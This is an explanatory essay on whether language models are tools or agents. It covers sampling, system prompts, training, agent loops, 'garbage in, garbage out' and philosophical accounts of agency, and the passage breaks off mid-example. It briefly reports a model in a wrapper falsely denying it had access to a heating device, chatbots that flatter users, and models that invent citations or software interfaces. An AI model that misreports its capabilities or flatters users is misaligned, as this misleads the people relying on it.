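# Are Language Models Tools or Agents? What Their Dependence on Prompts Shows

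## How prompts produce outputs, and what "tool" and "agent" mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The text a person gives the model is called the prompt, and the person who writes it is called the user.

People disagree about whether a language model is a tool or an agent. On the tool view, the model is an instrument with no aims of its own, and the people who use it deserve the credit or blame for the results. Defenders of this view often argue that a vague or mistaken prompt gets a poor answer and a careful one gets a good answer, so the output is only as good as the input and the person who wrote it. They conclude that the model is not an agent, meaning something that acts for goals or reasons of its own, and that the user must answer for what it produces. Critics can accept most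 of what they say about prompts and still reject these conclusions. The dispute is partly technical, about how a prompt leads to an output, and partly about what "tool" and "agent" mean.

### From text to text

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "so long and thanks for". Its imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks one token at random with these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

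A model's context is all the text it works from at a given moment. A neural network, in effect a very long calculation, turns the context into probabilities. The fixed numbers in that calculation, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights.

The probabilities of successive tokens multiply. In the textbook's example the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, while the chance of "all your" is about 0.07. *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) states the general rule, which for a given context comes to this:

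p(output | context, weights) = p(token 1 | context, weights) × p(token 2 | context, token 1, weights) × …

Drawing tokens one at a time is therefore equivalent to drawing a whole output once from p(output | context, weights), the probability distribution over outputs given the context and the weights.

The formula gives the probability of each possible output but doesn't determine which one is produced, so a good prompt can only make good outputs more likely. The same prompt can produce different text on a second try, which is called run-to-run variation. Whoever runs the model can reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, which controls how readily the program chooses a token other than the most likely one. Strictly, such settings also belong among the conditions. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a high probability means that a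 string of words is typical, not that it is correct, and that even an ungrammatical string has some small probability.

### Who writes the context

The user usually writes only part of the context. Most products put a system prompt before the user's text. It contains standing instructions from whoever runs the product, and the user often never sees it. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. The context may also include earlier turns of the conversation, files and web pages.

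*Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programmer's walk-through from Educated Guesswork, shows the raw text that two models receive. The programmer typed "My shirt is blue". Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral AI, received those four words after a system prompt of more than a hundred words, which stated the model's name and maker and instructed it to ask for clarification whenever a question was unclear. The user wrote only four words of that context and none of the model's roughly twenty billion weights. The model praised the colour and offered help with the shirt. Google's Gemma, which had no system prompt, received the same four words and replied with a smiling emoji and a question about the shade of blue. The user's words were the same in both cases, but the model, the rest of the context and the output differed.

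The model also keeps no record of a conversation. When the programmer next asked what colour the shirt was, the chat program sent only that question, and the reply was that the model had no way to know. Once the program resent the whole exchange with every turn, the answer was correct. In a long chat, then, the model's own earlier replies make up much of the text it works from. The weights do not change during a conversation, and whatever the model picks up from it is lost when the conversation ends.

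Some products also intervene after the model has finished. The University of Illinois course page *Reasoning, agents, and related LLM-using tools* describes chat services that send each answer back to a model, ask whether it contains hate speech or false claims, and show it to the user only if it passes.

### What training adds

A model's developer is the company or group that trains it. Jurafsky and Martin divide the training into four stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its weights after each error. A model at this stage does little more than continue text. When someone asked an early GPT model from OpenAI to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it returned a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

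Nothing was wrong with that prompt. Developers fix the problem with instruction tuning, which trains the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, so that a response becomes the likely continuation of an instruction. In the next stage, preference alignment, people or another model compare two candidate answers to a prompt, and training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The chosen answer need only be the better of the two. In one published dataset, the chosen reply to a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie contains a falsehood about American food labels, and it was chosen because the alternative was just "Yes". Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer rewards outputs that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

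How much the later training stages add is debated. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that they mostly raise the chance of a useful output on the first attempt, and that many of the underlying abilities come from pretraining. Even so, the later stages determine much of what a user sees. The same request for a stranger's social security number may get an answer or a refusal, depending on which examples the developer put into the training data. A prompt works as an instruction only because a developer has trained the model to treat it as one.

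### When outputs become inputs

Engineers call a language model an AI agent when it runs in a loop, taking actions and receiving their results. The model still only predicts tokens, but some of its outputs name an action, such as a web search, which an ordinary program around the model, called the wrapper, carries out.

Educated Guesswork builds a small AI agent of this sort and gives it a function for reading room temperatures. The wrapper puts a description of the function into the context. The programmer then asks for the current temperature. The model first outputs a line of structured text that calls the function for the "living room". The wrapper recognises the call, runs the function, adds the call and the result to the context, and runs the model again. This time the model outputs an ordinary sentence giving the temperature as 25°C, and the loop stops.

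The user asked the question, but the model added the living room, which nobody had mentioned. On some other runs, it generated a question about which room the user meant. The programmer had written the function to return 25 every time, without reading a thermometer.

A second function, for turning on the heating, at first returned an empty result. The model called it and then produced a reply denying that it had access to any such device. The programmer fixed this by making the function return a short sentence confirming that the heat was on. A user of the finished product would never have seen that sentence or known that the reply depended on it.

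Text from outside can also affect the next step. In a run that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, an AI agent searches for a program named Front Row and finds no page, only a list of similar titles. It then searches for one of those titles, which leads to the answer. Over a long task, the user's original request can become a small fraction of the context as web pages, files and the model's own earlier outputs fill the rest. The deployer is the person or company that starts such a system or puts a model into a product, and may also be the user.

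### Tools and agents

In everyday use, a tool is a thing people use to get something done. *Tools vs Agents*, a University of Washington teaching slide, contrasts a tool, which responds directly to its user and takes neither initiative nor responsibility, with an agent, which takes both and deals with other people on a client's behalf. An estate agent is an agent in this sense.

"Agent" also has a much wider meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace the English word to an alchemical treatise of 1471, where it meant a force that can act on matter. Bleach and every language model are agents in that sense, but the dispute does not depend on it.

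Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, ties agency to intentional action and intentional action to acting for a reason. Suppose a woman comes home and turns on the light to see, which alerts a burglar. She meant only to turn on the light, but alerting the burglar is also something she did, because it resulted from her intentional act. A motion sensor that switched on the same light would also alert the burglar, but it would not be acting in this sense. According to the most influential theory, the difference is that a desire, belief or intention causes the woman's movement in the right way. Other theories require less, and some allow for a minimal agency that involves no mental representation.

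Agents are widely thought to initiate their actions, an idea with roots in Aristotle's account of self-movement. This seems to count against calling a system an agent if it does nothing until a prompt or some other trigger starts it. But the philosopher Kieran Setiya has argued that guiding an action can be enough for intentional agency, even if the agent did not initiate it.

Something can also be both a tool and an agent, because "tool" describes how people use a thing and "agent" describes what the thing itself does. A police dog searching luggage is arguably both. So people using language models as tools doesn't settle whether the models are agents, and neither does engineers calling some of them AI agents.

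"Tool AI" is a separate idea, a proposal about what to build. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute, which worked on the dangers of very advanced AI, had overlooked a safer design. In his terms, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would score best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays its findings and leaves the decision to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies that systems free to act will be both more useful and more capable, so people will not stop at tools. Neither argument establishes whether present language models are tools or agents. If the test is whether a system carries out actions, the same weights count as a tool in a chat window and as an agent inside a program that runs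 their outputs.

### Garbage in, garbage out

The idea that a machine's output is only as good as its input predates electronic computers. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in nineteenth-century England, recalled that one member of each House of Parliament had asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone put in the wrong figures. He could not understand the confusion of ideas behind the question. He replied with the closest property he could think of, which he considered useless: an engine could be built to continue correctly after someone tampered with its wheels mid-calculation, as long as it had received the question properly at the start.

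The earliest printed use of the modern slogan "garbage in, garbage out" in Word Histories' *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022) is from a November 1957 newspaper article about the US Army's computer staff. In it William Mellin, a programmer, explains that a sloppily programmed problem gets an equally bad answer because the machine "can't think for itself". By garbage he meant the program, so he was blaming the programmer. *GIGO (1961)* (Zimmer, 2005) cites a July 1961 *Los Angeles Times* passage that quotes Vice-Admiral John Hayward and joins the slogan to the remark that the system "is only as good as the men who operate it", which shifts the blame to the operators. That December a reader, W. E. Patton, complained to the paper that data processing people had coined "Gigo" "to defend their position". A proper system, he wrote, would include controls to secure the right results.

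A language model's output depends on its input, but it can be better than that input. The slogan, taken literally, rules this out. Jurafsky and Martin report that worked examples in a prompt can improve a model's results even when the answers in the examples are wrong, apparently because the examples still show the task and the format.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument from prompts conflates three claims that people were already making by 1961. The first is the causal claim that the output depends on the input. The second is that the model is not an agent, as in Mellin's description of a machine that cannot think for itself. The third is that the user is responsible for the result, which was Hayward's point and what Patton objected to.

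Suppose a couple hire an architect to design an extension for an elderly parent and forget to mention that the parent uses a wheelchair. The architect draws two steps at the door. The drawings depend on the brief, since a fuller brief would have produced a ramp, but the architect is still clearly an agent who chose the steps for reasons. The dependence also doesn't settle who is to blame, because blame can change while the dependence stays the same. If the architect never asked who would live there, much of the fault is the architect's. If the architect asked and the couple didn't bother to reply, the fault is largely theirs. If the parent began to need the wheelchair only after the builders had finished, perhaps nobody is at fault.

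Classifying a language model as a tool also doesn't show that its user is to blame for its outputs. A hammer is a tool, but if its head flies off because of a bad weld, the manufacturer is more to blame than the carpenter.

To conclude that a model is a tool rather than an agent because its outputs depend on prompts, we therefore need a further premise, such as that a real agent's results would depend less on what other people tell it, or depend on it in a different way. Blaming the user for an output also takes a further premise. The man who typed "My shirt is blue" controlled only those four words, and a user would have to control enough of what decides the output, and be able to foresee enough of it, to answer for the result.

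## The case that a language model is a tool, only as good as its user

Careful defenders of the tool view don't rest it on prompts alone. Their writings contain four further premises, which together make the best case that a model is not an agent and that its user answers for the results:

1. A language model starts nothing unasked.
2. Its purposes come from the person using it.
3. Its outputs mean something only to people.
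4. The person can check, reject or rewrite an output before relying on it.

If a model has no initiative, no purposes and nothing it means to express, it is hard to see what would make it an agent. The user answers for the result because the user can check it, and anyone who passes on an output has in effect approved it. Many programmers already work by this rule. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted an essay on coding with them: "You've always been responsible for what you merge" (Willison, 2025). Developers merge code when they add it to a project's main version, and the rule applies whether a colleague or a model wrote it.

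Many critics of AI agents accept the premises about initiative and purpose. Gardner and Baulin (2025) report in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* that these critics think systems built on language models have no goals independent of their prompts. Gardner and Baulin themselves call the agency of such systems a facade. But they reserve full agency for things that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living organisms, so no existing machine meets their standard, however little it depends on prompts.

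AI agents make both premises somewhat harder to defend. In the temperature example, for instance, the model added a living room that nobody had mentioned. A defender of the tool view can reply that the user still supplied the purpose, which was to learn the temperature, and that the model only filled in how to do it.

### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) defends the premise about meaning in detail. The defence depends on intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something rather than intending to do something. Someone who looks into a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if no dog is there. Keshet calls this intentionality intrinsic, because the thought means something to the person who has it. A thermometer's intentionality is derived, because its reading of 22°C is about the temperature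 only because people designed it and read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake in the way a person does.

Keshet then argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, that is, can stand behind an action, justify it or repudiate it. A person who deliberately deceives someone acts as such an agent, but a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure does not. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard an action as one's own, which together make up the kind of free will that matters for responsibility. On Keshet's view, language models have neither, so they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

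The claim that models have neither needs the most support. Keshet points out that developers train them to predict tokens, an objective that captures statistical patterns in language rather than meaning or truth. The philosopher John Searle argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have any meaning of their own if a system connects them only to other symbols. Some models also take in images or sound, but Keshet cites studies in which these models still rely mostly on text.

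The title refers to the way a model's answers vary from run to run, which can look like choice. Keshet replies that a random draw makes an answer unpredictable but doesn't make the model its author, because an action is free when it belongs to the agent, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. The same applies to reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before an answer. Such a model may produce several candidate answers and select the most frequent, but on Keshet's account it doesn't endorse that answer as its own conclusion.

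Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make a model an agent, but randomness doesn't rule out agency either. A person who tosses a coin to pick a restaurant is still an agent, and a model set to always take the most likely token makes no random draws. The case against agency therefore depends on the claims about meaning and ownership, which Keshet defends against several objections.

In Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we treat a system as having beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour. Some people conclude that if this works well enough, the system is an agent. Keshet answers that a useful way of predicting a system doesn't show that its states mean anything to it. A follower of Dennett will ask what more there is to having a belief, and Keshet's answer already assumes that there is something more.

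Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a belief could exist in silicon as well as in a brain. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't give a system states that are meaningful for it. This is a good answer to someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Many would say that having the right causes and effects inside the system is what makes a state meaningful. Keshet relies here on Searle and Harnad, and functionalists have long disputed Searle's argument.

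Compatibilists think free will can exist even if every action has a prior cause, provided the action comes about in the right way, usually through a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that models follow statistical correlations and do not recognise reasons as reasons. Researchers can partly test this claim, because a system that responds to reasons should change its answer when the reasons change, although a positive result wouldn't show that the system recognised them as reasons. Keshet also discusses the sophisticated moral arguments that models produce. A model may output that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, and Keshet argues that neither output binds it.

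Keshet's account of training leaves out reinforcement learning. It describes training as the prediction of human-written text, with sampling used only afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs during training, and the developer can reward the correct ones. The training objective can therefore reflect whether an answer is correct as well as how people usually write, though this doesn't show that the outputs mean anything to the model.

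Keshet's conclusion is also narrower than the tool view, because something can be an agent without being morally responsible, like a toddler who acts for goals. The argument does not rely on the fact that outputs depend on prompts, so if it works, it would work equally well for a model that ignored its user. Keshet instead holds "human designers, deployers, users, and institutions" responsible, without dividing the responsibility among them.

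### People at the helm

In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) disagrees with the historian Yuval Harari, who said on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, distinguishes three ways of describing AI: as a competitor to people, as a collaborator and as a tool. Margaryan argues that only the last keeps the human "at the helm", acting through the machine to reach their own goals.

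Margaryan argues that agency requires forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, regulating one's own conduct) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and actions), and that machines currently lack these capacities. Margaryan rejects even the word "collaborator", because collaborators need a similar status and comparable moral responsibility. The essay offers no test of whether machines lack the four capacities. Much of it argues that AI should remain under human control and serve human purposes. Someone who thinks models are already agents could agree with that, and might think it more urgent.

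Margaryan also warns that people may become dependent on AI and on the logic built into it, and so become less autonomous. This is a problem for the premise that the purposes come from the person, because if the tool shapes what its users want, some of those purposes come partly from whoever designed it.

Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, is willing to call a model a collaborator. In an interview with IBM, however, she said that "the only accountable entity is the human being", no matter how much of the work the software did. Rossi and Margaryan disagree about the word "collaborator", but both deny that the machine can be held responsible.

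Rossi's habits fit the rule. When she asks a model for related research, she expects some of the citations to be wrong, so she opens each one to check that the paper exists and supports the claim. She is equally wary of chatbots' warmth. When her cat had two serious operations, a model gave her good questions for the surgeon, along with a request that she come back the next day with news. "But of course it doesn't care about my cat," she said. She attributes the model's sympathetic text to the sympathetic writing it learned from.

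She also describes people who find the rule hard to follow. A trained developer can read the code a model produces and catch the errors, but someone who can't program can't evaluate it and may miss a security hole. Since that person couldn't have spotted the hole, they could only be to blame for using code that nobody competent had checked. It may be fair to blame them for that, but then the fault lies in the decision to rely on the model, and a better prompt would not have removed it.

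### Makers and institutions

Two other accounts from 2025 also reject the view that AI is an agent, but they place much less responsibility on individual users.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses information about who makes and wants a product, and buyers can use it without knowing the details. A language model likewise condenses an enormous body of human writing and lets people rework it. People mistake the model for an agent partly because they have always used characters to pass on information, and the article describes chatbots as successors to characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

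The article gives most of the credit for a model's usefulness to people other than the user, though it mentions that getting useful information out of a model by prompting takes knowledge and ingenuity. It says that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's outputs. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi return to this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they describe language models as creating social relations between users and the people who wrote the training text, while the machine in between gives users the illusion that they are dealing with it alone. On this view, a model is not "only as good as its user", because its quality depends at least as much on the people whose writing went into it.

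This also means that the right response to a bad output may be a better institution, even when the user could have done more. Farrell and colleagues point out that societies developed editors, peer review and libel law to limit the harms of print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators to limit those of markets. People had to campaign for these protections and kept revising them.

The comparison with a library catalogue works better for a model that answers questions than for one running in a loop, which can take actions a catalogue can't, such as ordering books or writing to authors. Farrell and colleagues allowed that artificial agents are possible in principle, but they thought existing systems were very far from human capacities and that making language models larger would not turn them into agents. Their argument against agency is therefore more about what a model is than about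 what a wrapper can do with its outputs.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and say their thesis combines a description of present AI with a prediction and a recommendation. By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, not that its effects are easy to foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they note that AI companions and the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers.

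Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool, but they give developers and deployers the primary responsibility for mitigating accidents. They are sceptical of requiring a person to approve every output or action. Such review removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving outputs without properly checking them or a less careful competitor wins. This is a serious problem for the premise that users can check a model's work, because a person who can check any one output may still be unable to check them all. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and switches that stop it automatically when something goes wrong, most of which only a developer or deployer can set up.

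One of their examples shows that a tool's failure may have little to do with its user. The health software company Epic built a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would often mean that the doctor already suspected sepsis. Doctors could not have fixed this fault by using the system more skilfully.

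Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning suggests that users are responsible for deliberate misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or for stealing a password, because the information that makes the request harmful is in the attacker's plan. The attacker is clearly to blame, but Narayanan and Kapoor still look to institutions and other companies for protection, through email filters and browser warnings.

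Some companies have a financial interest in the idea that results depend on use, though that doesn't make it false. The software industry group BSA (2025) opposed strict liability for AI (liability without proof of fault), arguing that outcomes "depend heavily on how an AI tool is deployed". It would hold each company accountable for what it can control. That principle is reasonable, but it applies to developers too, since they control a great deal, including the training. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

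### Blaming the prompt

The tool view takes a simpler form in everyday arguments, where people blame a bad result on a bad prompt. In *Why Developers Blame AI for Their Own Thinking Gaps*, Parashar (2026) says that developers are too quick to conclude that the AI failed when its output is wrong or shallow. A reader, Ben Sinclair, replied that even the clearest prompt can produce code that calls software interfaces that don't exist.

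Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025) predicted that people would come to blame users for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. They would say the user should have picked a better model, written a better prompt or not given a language model that task. The prediction followed an exchange with experienced users. One of them dismissed a study of hallucinations because it had tested only GPT-4o, which that person almost never used. Only one of the three complaints about users concerns the prompt. Choosing a different model means choosing different weights, so if that fixes the problem, the fault was at least partly in the first model.

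People have good reasons to believe the prompting explanation. *Bimodal AI Beliefs* points out that heavy users have seen the difference between a model's best and worst outputs, and that better questions bring better results, which encourage further practice. Other people may never learn that phrasing matters, since this isn't explained in the products. Experiments can measure how much skill changes the result, but few regular users would say it changes nothing.

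However, something can take skill to use without being a tool. Willison (2026) quoted the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who compared the idea that using language models takes no skill to the idea that management has no learning curve because employees will do whatever the manager tells them. Employees are agents, and some managers get much better work out of them than others.

Other reasons for the belief are weaker. *The Art of Asking Better Questions of AI* (2026) suggests that advice on prompting appeals to people because it makes them feel in control of an opaque and unpredictable system. Variation between runs can strengthen that feeling. Suppose a prompt gets a good answer six times in ten. If a user gets a bad answer and rewords the prompt in a way that makes no difference, the next answer will still be good six times in ten, just as if they had rerun the original. When it is good, they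 will probably credit the new wording.

The charge that a prompt was not good enough is also nearly impossible to refute. Glyph (2026), in *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, asks critics not to tell him to "just" use a newer model or some favourite prompting trick, because someone can make that suggestion after any failure. In a sense the critic will almost always be right, since a user could paste the correct answer into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. So we can't fault the user just because some prompt would have worked. We also need to know that this user could reasonably have been expected to write it without already having the answer.

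Users have begun to object to being blamed for poor results. *Prompting is the Problem (?)* (2026) complains that for years only end users have been blamed, which drove them to books and workshops on better prompting. Its author would stop using a statistics program that could not be relied on for consistent and truthful results. *The Art of Asking Better Questions of AI* calls it a design failure if a system routinely gives poor results to people who don't know the right phrasing. In *That's a Skill Issue*, Nielsen describes apologising to a toolmaker for misusing his software, but the toolmaker took the confusion as a sign that the software might need to change.

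Programmers who defend the blunt version of this view often compare a model to a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. When a program crashes, the fault is usually the programmer's, not the compiler's. In *Long Live the Model, or YALP (yet another LLM post)*, Vázquez Acosta (2026) writes that this comparison implies a choice between two views: either language models are intelligent and can make errors, or they are just tools and the mistakes are the user's. Vázquez Acosta finds this choice unsatisfactory because no compiler produces code from a description in ordinary language, and programmers rely on compilers to check what language models produce. The choice is also false because tools can be defective. A compiler can have bugs, and the errors they cause are not the programmer's fault.

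### The calculator comparison

In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, Willison (2023) offered the comparison to stop people from using language models as search engines. A model can't store every fact in its training data, so a user who needs particular facts should paste them into the prompt and have the model summarise or rewrite them. Andy Baio pointed out that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input and a language model doesn't, and Willison accepted this as a flaw in the analogy.

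Anthony Bucci, whom Willison later quoted, made the broader objection that a chatbot's uses are open-ended and unspecified, whereas a calculator has a well-defined set of uses and a well-defined interface. People know what to expect when they press a calculator's keys. The University of Western Australia's *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’* makes a similar point: a calculator given 888 ÷ 8 returns 111 and does not add an invented legal case.

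Bucci's contrast explains why we normally blame the user when a calculator gives a wrong answer. The manufacturer has specified what each key does, so we can compare what the person entered with what they should have entered. Prompts usually have no such specification. If a model asked to shorten a contract drops an important clause, the user can't look up whether "shorten" permits that.

The best reply for the tool view is that many tools are hard to use and unpredictable. Willison himself calls language models "deceptively difficult" to use well and says people need to spend time learning where they go wrong. Even real calculators are harder to use than the comparison suggests. In *Calculators are needlessly bad*, Thimbleby (2000) examined a state-of-the-art model and found its design confusing and its documentation inadequate. Unpredictability also does not imply having aims, since a roulette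 wheel is highly unpredictable but nobody considers it an agent.

This reply works against anyone who thinks Bucci's contrast proves that a chatbot is an agent, but it makes the user harder to blame. If a tool's behaviour depends less on what people put into it, a bad result is weaker evidence that they put in the wrong thing. The defender then has to rely on the user's ability to check the output, and people are not always good at checking even when they know how. CSIRO's *Do you trust your calculator too much* describes an American experiment in which researchers gave students a calculator rigged to return wrong answers. One problem asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator gave 60 instead of 52. Only about one in five of the 120 students noticed anything wrong, and only four said at the end of the quiz that they thought the calculator had a problem.

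## The case that language models can be agents

People who think language models can be agents point to cases where a model seems to make choices to meet a goal. Typing 1994 − 1942 into a calculator settles what the answer should be, but asking a language model to plan a weekend in Lisbon for under €400 leaves it to choose the flights, hotel and museums. If the flights are expensive, the model may pick a cheaper hotel to compensate, and the simplest explanation is that it is trying to keep the trip under €400. Proponents can agree that the user's words started the process and that the model feels nothing about Lisbon, because they claim only that it acts for a goal. Whether they are right depends on how much agency requires, and the main accounts differ a great deal on this.

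### Goals as explanations

People who predict a chess computer's next move by asking which piece it wants to protect are taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance. Interpretationism bases a theory of belief and desire on this stance. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, the theory holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

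Lederman and Mahowald reached interpretationism through a problem for the view that models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses. They argue that this view can explain how models write new sentences, since a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it. New names are harder to explain. Suppose a model testing software finds a fault that nobody has noticed and calls it "the Tuesday bug" in its notes. No person has used that name for that fault, so it is unclear whose use makes the name refer to it. The problem is solved if the model itself meant the name to refer to the fault. Lederman and Mahowald don't insist on this solution, but they point out that an interpretationist can accept it without supposing that the model is conscious.

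For an interpretationist, the evidence that chatbots are agents is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations of the world and dispositions to act on them. They think research on models' internal calculations supports the first. For the second, they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for us to explain them as promoting its goals, and they find the evidence "not decisive". A model may argue for a new tax in one conversation and against it in the next, which makes it hard to say what its goals are. As *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* puts it, the model's "goal" depends on the task someone gives it.

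Other tendencies may be steadier. A welfare assessment of Anthropic's Claude 4, covered by Daily Nous (2025), found that the model's behavioural preferences were consistent across experiments. An interpretationist would count that consistency as evidence of a desire.

The philosopher David Chalmers accounts for the changes between conversations differently. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* suggests that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to a set of weights. The two arguments about the tax would then come from two such entities. Chalmers calls them "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not these are real.

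AI agents fit interpretationism better than a model that gives a single answer. One answer is compatible with many goals, but a system that tries one method, reads an error message, tries another and stops when the program works gives us much more behaviour to explain. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude that every viable interpretationist theory predicts that such systems have beliefs and desires. They conclude the same about theories that identify a desire with a disposition to act, without requiring feelings. They argue that most theories of desire don't require feelings, although a system that can't feel anything would have no desires if desiring something meant being disposed to feel pleasure at getting it.

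The test may be too easy to pass. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some versions of interpretationism imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that used simple rules to turn people's remarks into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about whoever was typing. Yet a modern model feels different in kind from ELIZA.

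An interpretationist can answer that we should attribute desires to a system only when doing so helps explain what it does. A short list of rules predicts everything ELIZA does, so adding a desire explains nothing more. The equivalent for a language model is a calculation too large for anyone to follow well enough to predict the next output. This reply is reasonable, but it makes agency depend partly on how well we can predict a system by other means. If engineers learned to predict a model's output easily from its weights, the model might stop counting as an agent without having changed.

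### Floridi's agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids the question of beliefs and desires. According to van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), Floridi holds that language models separate the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything, which makes them "intelligence-free agents". This view relies on Floridi and J. W. Sanders's 2004 definition of an agent as a system that is part of an environment and initiates a change in it, produces an effect or exerts power on it. Chatbots and AI agents meet this definition, but so do earthquakes, as Floridi and Sanders themselves said.

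Van Lier objects that "agent" on Floridi's definition means little more than "cause", so we need adjectives such as "moral" or "intelligence-free" to distinguish one kind of thing from another. This seems right. By that definition, a language model is an agent in roughly the sense that bleach is one, and defenders of the tool view can accept that.

Van Lier also doubts that a chatbot acts alone. It generates nothing without a prompt, and it produces meaningful text only with a suitable prompt and someone to judge the result. Van Lier therefore attributes the text to a "collaborative agent" made up of the user and the model, with the user in charge. The idea comes from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons. It fits a person revising a letter with a chatbot better than an AI agent that works for hours while nobody reads what it is doing, because van Lier's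 argument holds only as long as a human supervises the act.

Instead of Floridi's definition, van Lier proposes that something is an agent if things can be "up to" it. The phrase comes from the philosopher Helen Steward, who thinks much of the animal kingdom meets this condition. An animal has to eat, but when it eats and which route it takes to its food are up to the animal. Van Lier adds Edmund Husserl's idea that an agent follows stable patterns, shaped by its kind, its history and its surroundings, but can always depart from them.

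Van Lier leaves open whether language models meet this standard. Their probabilities supply the patterns, random sampling supplies departures from them, and training might count as a history. But Keshet's point that a random draw is not a choice applies here, and van Lier asks whether a model can decide not to respond. An AI agent has a stronger claim to agency than a chatbot, because it determines much of how it carries out a task. Van Lier finds the same difficulty with self-driving laboratories, which devise hypotheses and run their own chemistry experiments. They do work that only researchers could do before, but within narrow limits, so one could call them either autonomous or just highly automated.

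### A causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a definition that researchers can apply by experiment: agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Under this definition, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

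Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

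P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

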